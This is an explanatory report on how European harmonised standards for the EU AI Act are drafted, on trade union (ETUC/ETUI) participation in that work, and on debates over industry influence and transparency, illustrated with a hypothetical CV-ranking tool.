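# The ETUI and trade union participation in European AI standards

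## What do harmonised standards do in the AI Act, and who writes them?

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) represents national trade unions at EU level, and the European Trade Union Institute (ETUI) is its research and training institute. The ETUC takes part, without a vote, in the committee that drafts the technical standards supporting the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, the 2024 regulation that sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. The ETUI publishes analysis of what those standards mean for workers. Many of the systems that employers use to recruit, assess and manage staff count as high-risk under the Act. The Act only briefly covers how these systems must deal with biased data, errors or human supervision, and most of the detail will be in the standards.

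### Essential requirements and the presumption of conformity

Since 1985, the EU has regulated many products under its "New Approach". Under this approach, legislation contains only "essential requirements" and European standards supply the technical detail, as the European Commission explained in February 2026 to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Article 15 of the AI Act, for example, requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but it names neither a metric nor a threshold. A developer can turn to a harmonised standard for guidance on both. This is a European standard that a recognised standards organisation drafts at the Commission's request to support an EU law. For the AI Act, the organisations are CEN, the European Committee for Standardisation, and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical technology. Both are private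 associations whose members are national standards bodies.

Article 40 gives harmonised standards their legal force. If a high-risk system follows a harmonised standard whose reference the European Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that the system meets the corresponding requirements. This is called the presumption of conformity. In its 2025 request for AI standards, the Commission limited the presumption to the parts of Articles 9 to 15 that a standard actually covers. The presumption can be challenged, but according to the Commission's question-and-answer page, public authorities have to prove that a system does not conform.

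Harmonised standards are voluntary, and a provider, meaning the company that develops a system or places it on the market, may demonstrate compliance by other means. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, conclude that a firm that wants to stay competitive has little real choice but to use them. Otherwise it must show how its own specifications satisfy the essential requirements, which is harder than applying a ready-made standard. Their evidence comes from other product laws, since no provider has yet had to comply with the AI Act's high-risk rules. The AI Act creates the same incentive, if anything a stronger one, because its wording is so open.

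In *James Elliott Construction* (case C-613/14, October 2016), a builder had sued a supplier over stone fill that damaged a building in Dublin, and the dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for such material. The Court of Justice of the EU held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, although a private body wrote it, because its publication in the Official Journal has legal effects. In March 2024, in *Public.Resource.Org*, the Court added that there is an overriding public interest in access to such standards. The European Commission reads both judgments narrowly. In its view, a standard becomes part of EU law only when its reference appears in the Official Journal, so drafts and committee minutes remain outside. On that reading, outsiders have the least access to the text during the years when they could still change it.

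As an alternative to harmonised standards, Article 41 allows the Commission to adopt "common specifications", technical rules set out in an implementing act that also carry a presumption of conformity. It may do so when, for instance, the standards organisations miss their deadline or their standards do not sufficiently address fundamental rights, provided that no reference to a suitable standard is in the Official Journal or likely to appear there soon. A provider that departs from common specifications must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plan to use this power but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate, and that guidance could fill gaps in the meantime.

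### A CV-ranking tool

Suppose a software company sells employers a tool that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. The tool is high-risk under Article 6(2) and point 4 of Annex III, which covers employment, because its purpose is to filter applications and evaluate candidates. Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, but never those that profile people, as this tool does by scoring candidates on their work history.

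The company then has to satisfy Articles 9 to 15, which concern the system, and Article 17, which concerns the company's organisation. The Commission's first standardisation request, M/593, covered ten subjects that closely follow these articles. The right-hand column below shows what each subject could involve for the ranking tool.

| Article | Subject in the Commission's request | For the CV-ranking tool |
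|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | Identify foreseeable harms, such as low scores for people with career breaks, and reduce them |
| 10 | Governance and quality of datasets | Check whether past hiring records represent likely applicants, and look for bias |
| 11 | No separate subject | Compile the technical documentation |
| 12 | Record keeping through logs | Record which version ranked which applicant, and when |
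| 13 | Transparency and information for users | Explain to the employer what the scores mean and where the tool performs badly |
| 14 | Human oversight | Enable a recruiter to understand a ranking and override it |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (three subjects) | Choose and report accuracy measures; withstand faults and attacks |
| 17 | Quality management, including monitoring after sale | Maintain company procedures for all of the above |
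| 43 | Conformity assessment | Check the tool against the requirements before sale |

Even with a full set of standards, the company would keep a good deal of discretion. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's in-house science service, says that standards may be unable to prescribe accuracy thresholds or oversight measures for every system. It instead expects clear criteria for choosing them and evidence that the choice works. A standard on accuracy would therefore probably contain rules on how the company must pick a measure, test its CV-ranking tool against it and document the result, rather than a maximum error rate.

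The company must complete a conformity assessment before it sells the CV-ranking tool. Some products need approval from a notified body, an outside assessor that a member state has designated, usually a private firm. No one outside the company has to examine the CV-ranking tool before the sale, because Article 43 prescribes "internal control" for employment systems: the company verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and confirms that the tool matches the documentation. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking, which shows that a product meets EU rules and may circulate freely in the single market.

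This is why the standard's wording matters more here than it would for a product that an outside assessor inspects. A notified body can challenge a manufacturer on whether an "appropriate" level of accuracy is really appropriate. In the CV-ranking case the company judges that itself, and the standard is the only detailed text on the matter that anyone else helped write. An exact standard gives the company definite criteria to measure itself against, and a market surveillance authority can later check the same points. If the standard is loose, the company may interpret it generously and still enjoy the presumption of conformity, which the authority must then overturn. Gornet and Maxwell point out that providers of certain other high-risk systems have an extra incentive to apply harmonised standards, because doing so can spare them third-party assessment. The maker of the CV tool assesses itself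 either way, so it gains legal certainty from the standard but no exemption.

### From request to Official Journal

The Commission sent request M/593 to CEN and CENELEC on 22 May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman's letter to the Commission's president, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. That was more than a year before the Act became law. An amended request, M/613, replaced it in June 2025 to match the final text. Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which the two organisations set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. Experts from companies, universities, public bodies and civil society write the text in its working groups. Most of them join through their national standards body, which generally charges a membership fee. Commission officials attend as observers and explain the law and comment on drafts, but they do not write the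 standards or vote on them.

A working group begins with a working draft, which circulates for comment. When the group considers the text mature, the committee holds an internal ballot on it. The Commission then checks the text. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that, at the committee's plenary meeting in November 2025, officials confirmed they would assess every requested standard before its release for public comment. The checklist is fairly strict on paper. Requirements must leave no room for arbitrary choices, tests must be reproducible, and the text must not reinterpret the law.

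The check has had some effect. Adopting the existing ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, would have saved time, but the European Commission rejected it as a basis for compliance with Article 17, partly because it rests on a different concept of risk. The Joint Research Centre had pointed out in 2024 that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, whereas the Act addresses harm to individuals. An employer with plenty of applications may tolerate a tool that wrongly discards a tenth of good candidates, even though each of those candidates loses a chance at the job.

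The draft then goes to public enquiry, where it is open for comment and carries the prefix prEN (draft European standard). Anyone from a country with a seat in CEN or CENELEC may comment through the national standards body, even if they are not members of it. According to the ETUC newsletter, some national consultations close before the European deadline. After the committee has worked through the comments, the text goes to a formal vote.

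Countries vote at these late stages through their national standards bodies, such as Danish Standards in Denmark and AFNOR in France. The experts who worked on a text have no personal vote in its adoption, and neither do European organisations such as the ETUC, so a trade union that wants to influence the outcome has to persuade national committees one by one. In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work. According to the online reference site Longterm Wiki, these measures allow a draft to skip the separate formal vote if the vote at the enquiry stage is positive. This saves months, but national bodies lose the chance to vote on the text as it stands after the comments.

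A standard adopted by CEN and CENELEC gives a presumption of conformity only once the Commission publishes its reference. The standard must include an annex (Annex Z) that matches its clauses to the articles of the Act, and the Commission must assess the final text before publication. The European Parliament or a member state can still lodge a formal objection afterwards, and the Commission may then keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

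So far one AI standard has completed the whole process. EN 18286 sets out a quality management system for providers of AI systems, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) lists hiring among the main high-risk uses that make such a standard necessary. Its public enquiry closed on 22 January 2026, and it had passed the formal vote by 10 July, as Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) reported. The Commission published its reference on 14 October 2026, almost three years and five months after M/593, through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert's database entry *CEN CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*. The standard covers how the CV-ranking company should organise its procedures under Article 17, but not how it should test its tool for bias.

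### The delay and the Digital Omnibus

The Act originally required high-risk systems of the Annex III kind, including the CV-ranking tool, to comply from 2 August 2026. The standards were due in April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed this deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026. The Joint Research Centre pointed to the difficulty of reaching consensus on what each new standard should cover, while Commission officials at the November 2025 plenary mainly blamed a shortage of technical expertise. Both explanations are plausible, and the two problems make each other worse, since a handful of specialists has to settle every disagreement.

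In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk rules until the necessary standards and other support were available. The legislators chose fixed dates instead. The second recital of their amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, lists the late standards as one reason why compliance had become more burdensome than expected (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) noted that the law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. The duties for Annex III uses, including recruitment and the management of workers, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside products already covered by EU safety legislation apply from 2 August 2028.

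The postponement also has a lasting effect. Another law firm's summary, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), explains that an Annex III system already on the market before 2 December 2027 comes under the high-risk requirements only if it is substantially modified afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private employer could therefore spend years using an unmodified CV-ranking tool that went on the market in early 2027, and its maker would never have to carry out the assessment described above.

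The new dates apply whether or not the standards are finished. In July 2026 the drafts on bias and on data quality, the two most relevant to how a recruitment tool treats applicants, had not yet reached public enquiry. If they are unfinished in December 2027, the company with a new CV-ranking tool will still have to comply with Article 10. Unless the Commission decides to write common specifications after all, the company will have to interpret the article itself and will not have the presumption of conformity.

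## How do trade unions take part in the committee, and what have they proposed?

The ETUC formally represents trade unions in JTC 21. It sends experts and submits comments in its own name, while the ETUI contributes research and training. Neither the ETUC's newsletters on standards nor its January 2026 talk to CEN and CENELEC committee officers lists an ETUI researcher as a member of JTC 21. All four contacts on the talk's last slide have ETUC addresses. An ETUI researcher could still be among the ETUC's experts, since the slides give their number but not their names.

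The ETUI and the ETUC sometimes work on the same subject in different ways. In December 2024 the ETUI held a conference on gender in occupational health and safety. At the time, the ETUC was asking for a gender perspective in the revision of ISO 45001, an international standard for managing safety at work (ETUC, 2025). With AI standards, too, drafters can ignore an ETUI paper, but the editor of a draft has to deal with an ETUC comment because it enters the committee's procedure.

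### Rights without a vote

The ETUC has a place on the committee because of Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's general law on standardisation. Annex III of that regulation (not to be confused with Annex III of the AI Act) provides for EU funding of organisations that represent workers, consumers, the environment or small firms in standard-setting. The ETUC is the recognised stakeholder organisation for workers, and ANEC is its counterpart for consumers.

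Without this status, the ETUC would have to rely on national standards bodies for news of planned standards. Isabelle Schömann, then an ETUC confederal secretary, said that direct access lets the confederation spot relevant projects in good time (*The ETUC*, an interview with KAN, Germany's commission for occupational safety and standardisation). Spotting them takes some work because a standard's title and scope do not always show whether it will affect workers.

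According to the slides of the January talk, CEN-CENELEC's *Annex III Organizations* (2026), a recognised organisation can read the working documents and the other standards they refer to. This is a privilege because the details of a draft stay confidential until the public enquiry. The ETUC is an observer in JTC 21. It can attend plenary meetings and report on its activities, as it did in Stavanger in May 2025, but it cannot vote in the committee's ballots.

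In the working groups, the ETUC's delegates have the same rights as the other experts. For example, a delegate could propose a sentence on how the maker of a CV-ranking tool should treat career breaks, and argue for it on equal formal terms with an expert from a company that sells such tools. This is probably the ETUC's most valuable right, because wording is much easier to change at this stage than after 34 national bodies have formed a view on it.

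The ETUC may also comment during the public enquiry and again during the formal vote. Many others can also comment at the enquiry. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, Adam Leon Smith counted 17 organisations with partner or liaison status in JTC 21 that could comment on the quality management draft.

CEN and CENELEC also reserve a right of opinion for the recognised stakeholder organisations. The ETUC may declare itself favourable or unfavourable to a draft at the enquiry and at the formal vote. Every national body can see the opinion while the ballot is open, and CEN and CENELEC present it together with the results. The opinion does not count towards the outcome, so a draft that enough national bodies approved would pass even if the ETUC objected.

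The ETUC told the committee officers that the opinion was "nice to have" but had "limited teeth", and that the ETUC used it very little. That judgement seems fair, because an unfavourable opinion can alert a national committee to a problem but only affects the result if somebody on that committee votes accordingly. The exceptional measures of October 2025 weaken the right further, because when a draft skips the formal vote, there is no second chance to give an opinion and no second round of comments.

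The ETUC depends on its national affiliates to influence the votes by joining the "mirror committees" in which each country prepares its position. It said in January that it does not have 34 experts of its own, one for each member of CEN and CENELEC. The affiliates' ability to take part varies. According to the ETUC, many union experts sit on the mirror committees of the Swedish body, SIS, because Swedish authorities actively support workers' participation. ANEC, which has the same difficulty, formed a task force in early 2025 to prepare nine people from eight countries for national committees on AI, according to the ETUC newsletter of June 2025.

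These rights do not extend to the International Organisation for Standardisation (ISO), where the ETUC has no automatic place. This affects the AI Act because ISO and its electrotechnical counterpart, the IEC, are leading the work on the logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970. In its February 2026 newsletter, the ETUC expected that standard to support at least part of Article 12, on record keeping. Unions can comment on the European version at enquiry, but they have no guaranteed seat in the group that writes it. Schömann said in the KAN interview that the ETUC wanted international standards to meet the participation requirements of Regulation 1025/2012 before Europe used them.

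The regulation may soon change. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), the Commission proposed new rules in October 2026 to speed up standard-setting, let other standards developers contribute, and allow wider use of outside specifications under defined conditions. If more of the technical detail came from outside CEN and CENELEC, the ETUC's automatic access would matter less unless the new rules extended it to those other developers.

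### Fewer than four full-time posts

The ETUC's secretariat has about 55 staff, and the equivalent of 3.6 full-time posts oversees its work on standards. Between 14 and 17 experts represent it on technical committees. These figures cover every subject the ETUC works on, including AI, protective gloves for hairdressers, face masks, emergency stop devices and wind turbines. A committee of delegates from national unions and European trade union federations meets twice a year to set the political direction, and smaller task forces, including one on AI, deal with individual standards.

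With so few people, the ETUC has to be selective. It joins a technical committee if the standard directly affects workers, if it can find somebody with the necessary expertise, and if it has the resources to stay for several years. AI met the first condition early on. Schömann said the ETUC was devoting significant resources to AI even before the Act became law, but she named the lack of union expertise in information technology as a major challenge.

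The ETUC newsletter of February 2026 describes the workload that winter. In December one working group of JTC 21 circulated a revised draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, with the editor's answers to earlier comments. Experts who disagreed with an answer had until 4 January to ask for reconsideration, and the group discussed the requests on 7 and 9 January. Another group held a three-day workshop in Delft in early January on the drafts on bias and data quality. The enquiry on quality management closed later that month, and requests for reconsideration of the draft on accuracy and robustness were due on 27 January. A large company can assign a different specialist to each of these texts, but the ETUC's experts had to cover them alongside their other work, starting over the Christmas holidays.

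### The ETUC's comments, from 2022 to 2026

The ETUC first commented on the Commission's request for the standards, well before any of the current drafts existed. On 20 May 2022, while the AI Act was still under negotiation, the Commission issued a draft of the request, which later became M/593. CEN and CENELEC formed an ad hoc group to prepare a response, and the ETUC, as a member, submitted its comments before the first meeting on 10 June. According to CEN-CENELEC, the group received so many comments that it scheduled three more meetings that month so that it could send the Commission a single reply by the end of June.

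In June 2025, JTC 21 held an internal ballot on the drafts for risk management (prEN 18228) and quality management (prEN 18286). The ETUC's AI task force met on 13 June to review both and prepared a joint set of comments, which the ETUC sent to the responsible working group. CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act* describes the aim as standards that reflect workers' needs and contain strong safeguards, but lists no individual amendments.

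The risk management draft is the broader of the two. It supports Article 9 of the Act and covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout an AI system's life, with explicit attention to vulnerable people. It also contains methods for deciding whether a provider's measures reduce risk to an acceptable level. This standard would shape how the CV-ranking company judges whether a remaining disadvantage for some applicants is tolerable. The quality management draft would affect workers less directly.

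The two drafts have since moved at different speeds. prEN 18286 reached public enquiry on 30 October 2025 but was not approved. The ETUC newsletter reported that it fell short on both the number of national bodies in favour and the count weighted by population. The draft also attracted 1,288 comments, and the working group set aside five days in London in March 2026 for disputed answers to them. Because the enquiry vote was negative, the draft could not skip the formal vote, which gave everyone with a right to comment another opportunity to do so. The formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to the catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The standard passed, and its reference is now in the Official Journal.

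Critics such as the ETUC may not have caused the ballot to fail. The ETUC had no vote, and the newsletter does not break down the 1,288 comments by sender or subject. National bodies may have rejected the draft for reasons that had little to do with workers.

prEN 18228 is still a draft. JTC 21 finalised it in December 2025 and submitted it to the Commission for the check that precedes an enquiry, and the enquiry version carries the date May 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* gave the end of July as the closing date. The German standards body's catalogue, in the entry DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), shows a comment period from 11 September to 11 November, which is hard to reconcile with a European deadline in July. CEN and CENELEC have not announced a vote to adopt the standard.

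The ETUC's most recent recorded proposals concern prEN 18283, on bias. JTC 21 circulated a working draft in March 2026, and during the five-week consultation the ETUC proposed additional guidance on mitigating bias. This is the most specific description of any ETUC proposal on the AI standards, but it leaves open whether the additions would be requirements, which a user of a European standard must fulfil to claim conformity, or recommendations, which a user may disregard. If they became recommendations, the maker of the CV-ranking tool could skip them and still claim to follow the standard.

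According to the February newsletter, the bias draft addresses bias that the provider or deployer did not intend, whether it comes from the data or from the design of the algorithm. On that description, the standard would cover a recruitment tool that accidentally penalises career breaks but might not cover one that an employer deliberately configured to do so, although discrimination law could still apply. JTC 21 had hoped to submit the draft to the Commission by 15 June 2026, but the draft had still not reached public enquiry in July.

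CEN-CENELEC's notices about the ETUC's work mention comments on risk management, quality management and bias. They mention none on the human oversight draft, which will influence whether a recruiter can sensibly overrule a ranking. The ETUC may well have commented on that draft without announcing it. If it did not, the January timetable would be enough to explain why.

### The Inclusiveness Task Group

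The ETUC also helps lead JTC 21's Task Group on Inclusiveness, which is part of the committee's strategic advisory group. The task group examines who takes part in drafting standards and looks for ways to involve more people. Philippe Saint-Aubin of the ETUC chaired it alone until spring 2025, when Cezara Popovici of ANEC became co-chair, according to the ETUC's April 2025 newsletter. The group surveyed the committee's members in 2025.

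Its most regular product is the *Inclusiveness Newsletter*, for which the ETUC provides the secretariat. The newsletter had reached its thirteenth edition by February 2026 and goes to several hundred people. Each issue lists the drafts in preparation, the open ballots and the next steps. It may be the easiest way for a national union official without a seat on any committee to learn that a consultation is about to begin. The newsletter does not argue the unions' case. The task group reviews its contents, and a first-page notice states that it does not represent the official position of the bodies it quotes.

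In 2025 the group also tried to involve outsiders in work on the risk management standard. On 4 February it held a webinar with the AI Standards Hub, a British initiative, that drew more than 350 participants. An online workshop for invited representatives of civil society followed on 22 April, where the standard's editors presented its overall structure and participants gave their views (ETUC, 2025). The draft could still change at that point, since it went to its internal ballot only in June. But its details were still confidential, so participants had little basis for proposing exact wording. The ETUC's reports on the workshop do not mention any resulting change to the draft.

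### The difficulty of tracing influence

It is hard to tell whether the unions' 2022 comments influenced M/593, the final request that the Commission published a year later. Comparing the ETUC's demands with the text would probably be the best test, but CEN-CENELEC's notice about the comments does not list the demands, and the Commission was due to receive a consolidated reply from the whole ad hoc group. The subjects of M/593 are weak evidence of union influence, because they mirror the Act's own articles and the Commission would have needed nearly all of them whatever the unions had asked for.

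Even a close match between an ETUC demand and the text of M/593 would be weak evidence that the ETUC had influenced it. If the ETUC had asked for a clause obliging CEN and CENELEC to involve civil society, and M/593 contained one, the clause could have come from elsewhere. Regulation 1025/2012 already requires the standards organisations to encourage such participation, and ANEC had good reason to ask for the same thing. Better evidence would be an unusual demand that only the ETUC had made, that was missing from the Commission's draft of May 2022, and that appeared in similar words in the final request.

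Checking whether an ETUC comment changed a standard requires four documents: the draft that the ETUC read, its comment, the editor's answer and the next draft. All four normally exist. According to the February 2026 newsletter, editors of several drafts circulated their answers together with the revised text. But these papers stay inside the committee, and the public sees only the enquiry draft and the finished standard. The ETUC's comments of June 2025 on risk management concerned an earlier version. By the time the enquiry draft appeared in May 2026, the working group had also gone through other experts' comments, JTC 21 had revised the scope, and the Commission had received the text for assessment. A sentence in the enquiry draft that protects workers could therefore have come from any of these stages.

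The ETUC's and ANEC's own accounts of their participation are credible, but they mostly describe effort and do not show how much the text changed as a result. The ETUC reports that it has contributed actively to the drafts. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC similarly states that its experts contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning and argued for clear requirements.

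The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, has seen more of the process than most outsiders. During her inquiry into how the Commission oversees the AI standards, she received documents for inspection that included material from the standards organisations (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, letter, April 2026). She closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration (European Ombudsman, case record, 2026). Two days later, her office announced that she had nevertheless asked the Commission for more transparency in how the standards organisations develop these texts (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The most useful step for judging union influence would be to publish the comments and the editors' answers once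 a standard is finished. Confidentiality would still protect the negotiations, and anyone could check which of the ETUC's proposals the drafters had accepted.

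## Do companies dominate the drafting, and what could balance them?

### The ETUI's argument

The ETUI criticised AI standards before the Commission proposed the AI Act. Ponce Del Castillo (2020), in *Labour in the age of AI*, an ETUI policy brief, grouped standards with ethical guidelines and codes of conduct as forms of self-regulation. Her examples were ISO and the standards association of the IEEE, an international engineers' organisation, where mainly paying members write the texts. She accepted standards for technical matters but not for ethics or human behaviour. She also objected that a small number of people draft standards outside the democratic legislative process.

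"Self-regulation" describes the IEEE's voluntary standards better than it describes harmonised ones, which the Commission has to request and later approve. The objection about who writes the standards applies to both.

Giorgi (2024) developed that objection in *Standardising AI*. Her chapter appeared in an ETUI book, though she represents the ETUC in standard-setting. She reasons that because harmonised standards have legal effect, whoever decides their content helps decide what the AI Act requires in practice. Anyone may take part in principle, but she argues that industry dominates because large companies benefit directly from the work and can pay for it. Unions have no financial interest in it and take part only to defend the people they represent. She concludes that if lawmakers leave the technical content to industry alone, they make companies with a financial stake responsible for protecting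 the public interest.

Her main evidence that industry dominates is a 2015 independent review, which found that industry was the main user of European standards and the leading contributor to technical work. The review covers every sector and predates JTC 21 by six years, so it cannot establish who writes the AI standards.

Giorgi also worries about standards that begin outside Europe. When she wrote, ISO, the IEC and the IEEE were developing most AI standards. Regulation 1025/2012 does not bind these bodies, so they have no duty under it to help unions participate, and their standards need not follow EU law or values. CEN and CENELEC can still adopt an international text as a European standard. By then the international body may have settled the main questions without any union taking part. Giorgi therefore supports the ETUC's demand that international drafting meet the European participation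 requirements, and wants unions to have a say in which texts Europe adopts.

### Who can afford to take part

Suppose the maker of the CV-ranking tool spends €100,000 a year on an expert in JTC 21 and has 2,000 employers as customers. The expert costs €50 per customer, which the company can add to its price. The company may also save money later, because a standard that resembles its existing test procedures would cost less to follow. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties described this incentive in *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. He said that companies offer their internal policies as drafting material, and that those that already have a policy can frame the discussion.

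A union that secures a better clause on career breaks has no product to sell as a result. The clause benefits job applicants across the EU, most of whom will never hear of it or pay the union for it.

National standards bodies charge membership fees, and experts usually pay for their own travel and hotels. A multinational with offices in several countries can join the national body in each of them. One participant from a non-profit organisation told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to the documents.

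EU grants cover part of the gap. According to the European Commission, the ETUC receives an average of €366,000 a year for standardisation on all subjects. ECOS, the environmental organisation, receives €833,000 and ANEC €1.37 million, while Small Business Standards (SBS), which represents small firms, has received €1.65 million in project grants. The ETUC's share is less than 9% of the total. The Commission's evaluation of the regulation found that EU funding mostly offsets these organisations' costs. This is weak evidence that the money is sufficient, because an organisation that can afford fewer than four posts has low costs to offset.

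### Counting the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory compiled its own list of 143, mostly by searching LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee or whom others described as involved.

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
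| Remainder | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together make up 55% of the listed members, so the group claims that industry has a majority. The Commission had told the group that more than 200 experts were involved, so the list covers at most about seven in ten of them, and the group could not confirm every membership. The group saw no reason to suspect that some kinds of member were more likely to appear on the list than others. That seems optimistic, because a seat on the committee helps consultants win clients, while civil servants have little reason to advertise theirs.

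The Inclusiveness Task Group's 2025 survey asked JTC 21's experts whose interests they represented. In February 2026, the European Commission told the Ombudsman that the survey had found that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. But thirteen months earlier, in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the Commission had acknowledged that industry was still the majority.

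The word "independents" may explain much of the difference. If consultants described themselves that way in the questionnaire, the same committee could produce both results. When the 24 consultants in the campaign group's list are not counted as industry, industry's share falls from 55% to 38%. But a consultant may be working for a technology company, and committee members do not have to declare their clients. Outsiders cannot check this explanation because the full survey results are on an internal platform, and the Commission gave neither a response rate nor separate figures for each group.

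Companies and their consultants probably hold about half the seats in JTC 21. The largest technology firms hold far fewer, so if they dominate the committee, they must do so by some means other than numbers. Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Google together had at least 11 current employees on the list, slightly fewer than the 13 people from civil society. More than half of the corporate representatives came from European companies, most of which had only one person there.

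### Influence over the text

Working groups decide by consensus, so an opinion that seems to come from many countries carries weight. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had raised their hands to make very similar points, and that all of them turned out to have the same line manager. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, also described experts from different countries defending comments by colleagues at the same company. These anecdotes come from an investigation based on interviews with just over ten people, several of them anonymous. The committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, did not confirm the tactic but did confirm the motive. He said on the record that global companies want European standards to be as close as possible to international ones, and that many participants prefer best practice to enforceable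 requirements.

Most members may have little effect on the wording. An officer on one national AI committee estimated that about twenty people kept track of the work and at most five wrote. In a group like that, one persistent union expert could influence the text more than dozens of company members who rarely speak. Civil society participants told the investigators that they were improving the protection of fundamental rights. But it is difficult to stay among the few who write. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025), JTC 21's new calendar sets strict time limits for resolving comments, which suits organisations with staff to spare.

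The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard, is a better test of company influence because its outcome is known. An expert who sat on both the European committee and its international counterpart described a "big push" by large American technology companies to use it for the Act's quality management requirements. A Microsoft employee was the editor of both the international text and the European one. But JTC 21 agreed to go through the international text line by line, keeping what matched the Act and departing from the rest, and the Commission ruled the international standard unsuitable. The argument delayed the start of the work by more than a year. Some interviewees suspected that large companies wanted such delays but offered no direct evidence.

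The same expert said that ISO's concept of risk would have let companies weigh harm to people's rights against opportunity and profit, and that nobody had challenged it at international level until JTC 21 had to apply it to a law. This supports Giorgi's concern about imported standards, though the Act's wording apparently did more to expose the problem than the presence of unions or consumer groups.

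At the end of 2023, 35% of CEN's standards and 81% of CENELEC's were direct adoptions of international ones. Corporate Europe Observatory found in late 2024 that more than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing closely resembled ISO/IEC texts. Companies employed six of the seven editors listed for those texts. An editor cannot impose a text on a committee, but changing a finished document takes more effort than defending it, and the people seeking changes have the least time.

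### Expertise, national votes and official checks

The European Commission considers industry's central role reasonable because turning legal requirements into specifications takes technical experts, and companies are the main users of the result. The shortage of expertise that officials complained of in November 2025 strengthens this argument, since a committee without industry's engineers would be even slower. Engineers are the right people to design a reproducible test of the CV-ranking tool's accuracy, but their training gives them no special authority to decide how many good candidates the tool may wrongly reject.

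A more balanced committee might not find that second question easier. *Standardised bias?*, an article on the role of the standards bodies under the AI Act, describes a dilemma that several commentators have raised. The bodies can answer such questions themselves, though they arguably lack the legitimacy to do so, or they can seek agreement among groups with diverging interests, which may be impossible while experts still disagree about how to detect and reduce bias. Adding unions and consumer groups makes any compromise more legitimate but deadlock more likely.

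Countries vote on the finished drafts, but the national committees that prepare those votes are hardly more balanced than JTC 21, at least in the few countries that publish their membership. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry held more than half the places on the French committee, against 4% for civil society. In the Netherlands 30 of 52 members came from industry, and in Britain two of 89 came from civil society. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. The head of a delegation has to present the position that the national committee agreed, so Microsoft does not gain three votes, but its staff have a prominent part in the discussions that produce those positions.

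National bodies sometimes reject a draft, as they did with the quality management standard in January 2026. Their votes prevent any one country from imposing a text, but do much less to prevent one industry from being well represented in many countries at once.

The Commission's assessment is a stronger safeguard. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together. Seven officials are registered as observers in JTC 21. But the Commission maintains that it may not interfere with a standard's technical content once the text satisfies the law. The Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so a demanding method and a lenient one might both pass, and the working group would choose between them. Although the review can keep a standard from falling below the Act's requirements,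 it cannot make the drafters pick the option that protects workers best.

To object formally to a standard, a member state or the European Parliament has to show that the standard does not entirely satisfy the legal requirements. A complaint that companies dominated the working group would not be enough.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory took its findings to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, have consultants name their clients, and make minutes and working documents public. It also asked for rules on balanced membership like those for the Commission's own expert groups. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 26 September with thirteen questions. She noted that the Commission had denied responsibility for how the standards bodies work, which was hard to reconcile with the Court's demand for "detailed monitoring"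 of them.

In its reply, the European Commission accepted that it had to monitor the process but rejected most of the proposed changes. It said it did not have the experts' affiliations because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each person. It also said it would have to refuse access to preparatory documents because releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It considered the rules for expert groups unsuitable because members must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude every company that makes AI systems.

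The last objection is valid for conflicts of interest but not for disclosure, because a Microsoft engineer could name their employer publicly and stay on the committee. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on the standards bodies' business model. Those bodies earn money by selling standards, and it is difficult to see how publishing a list of employers would reduce their sales.

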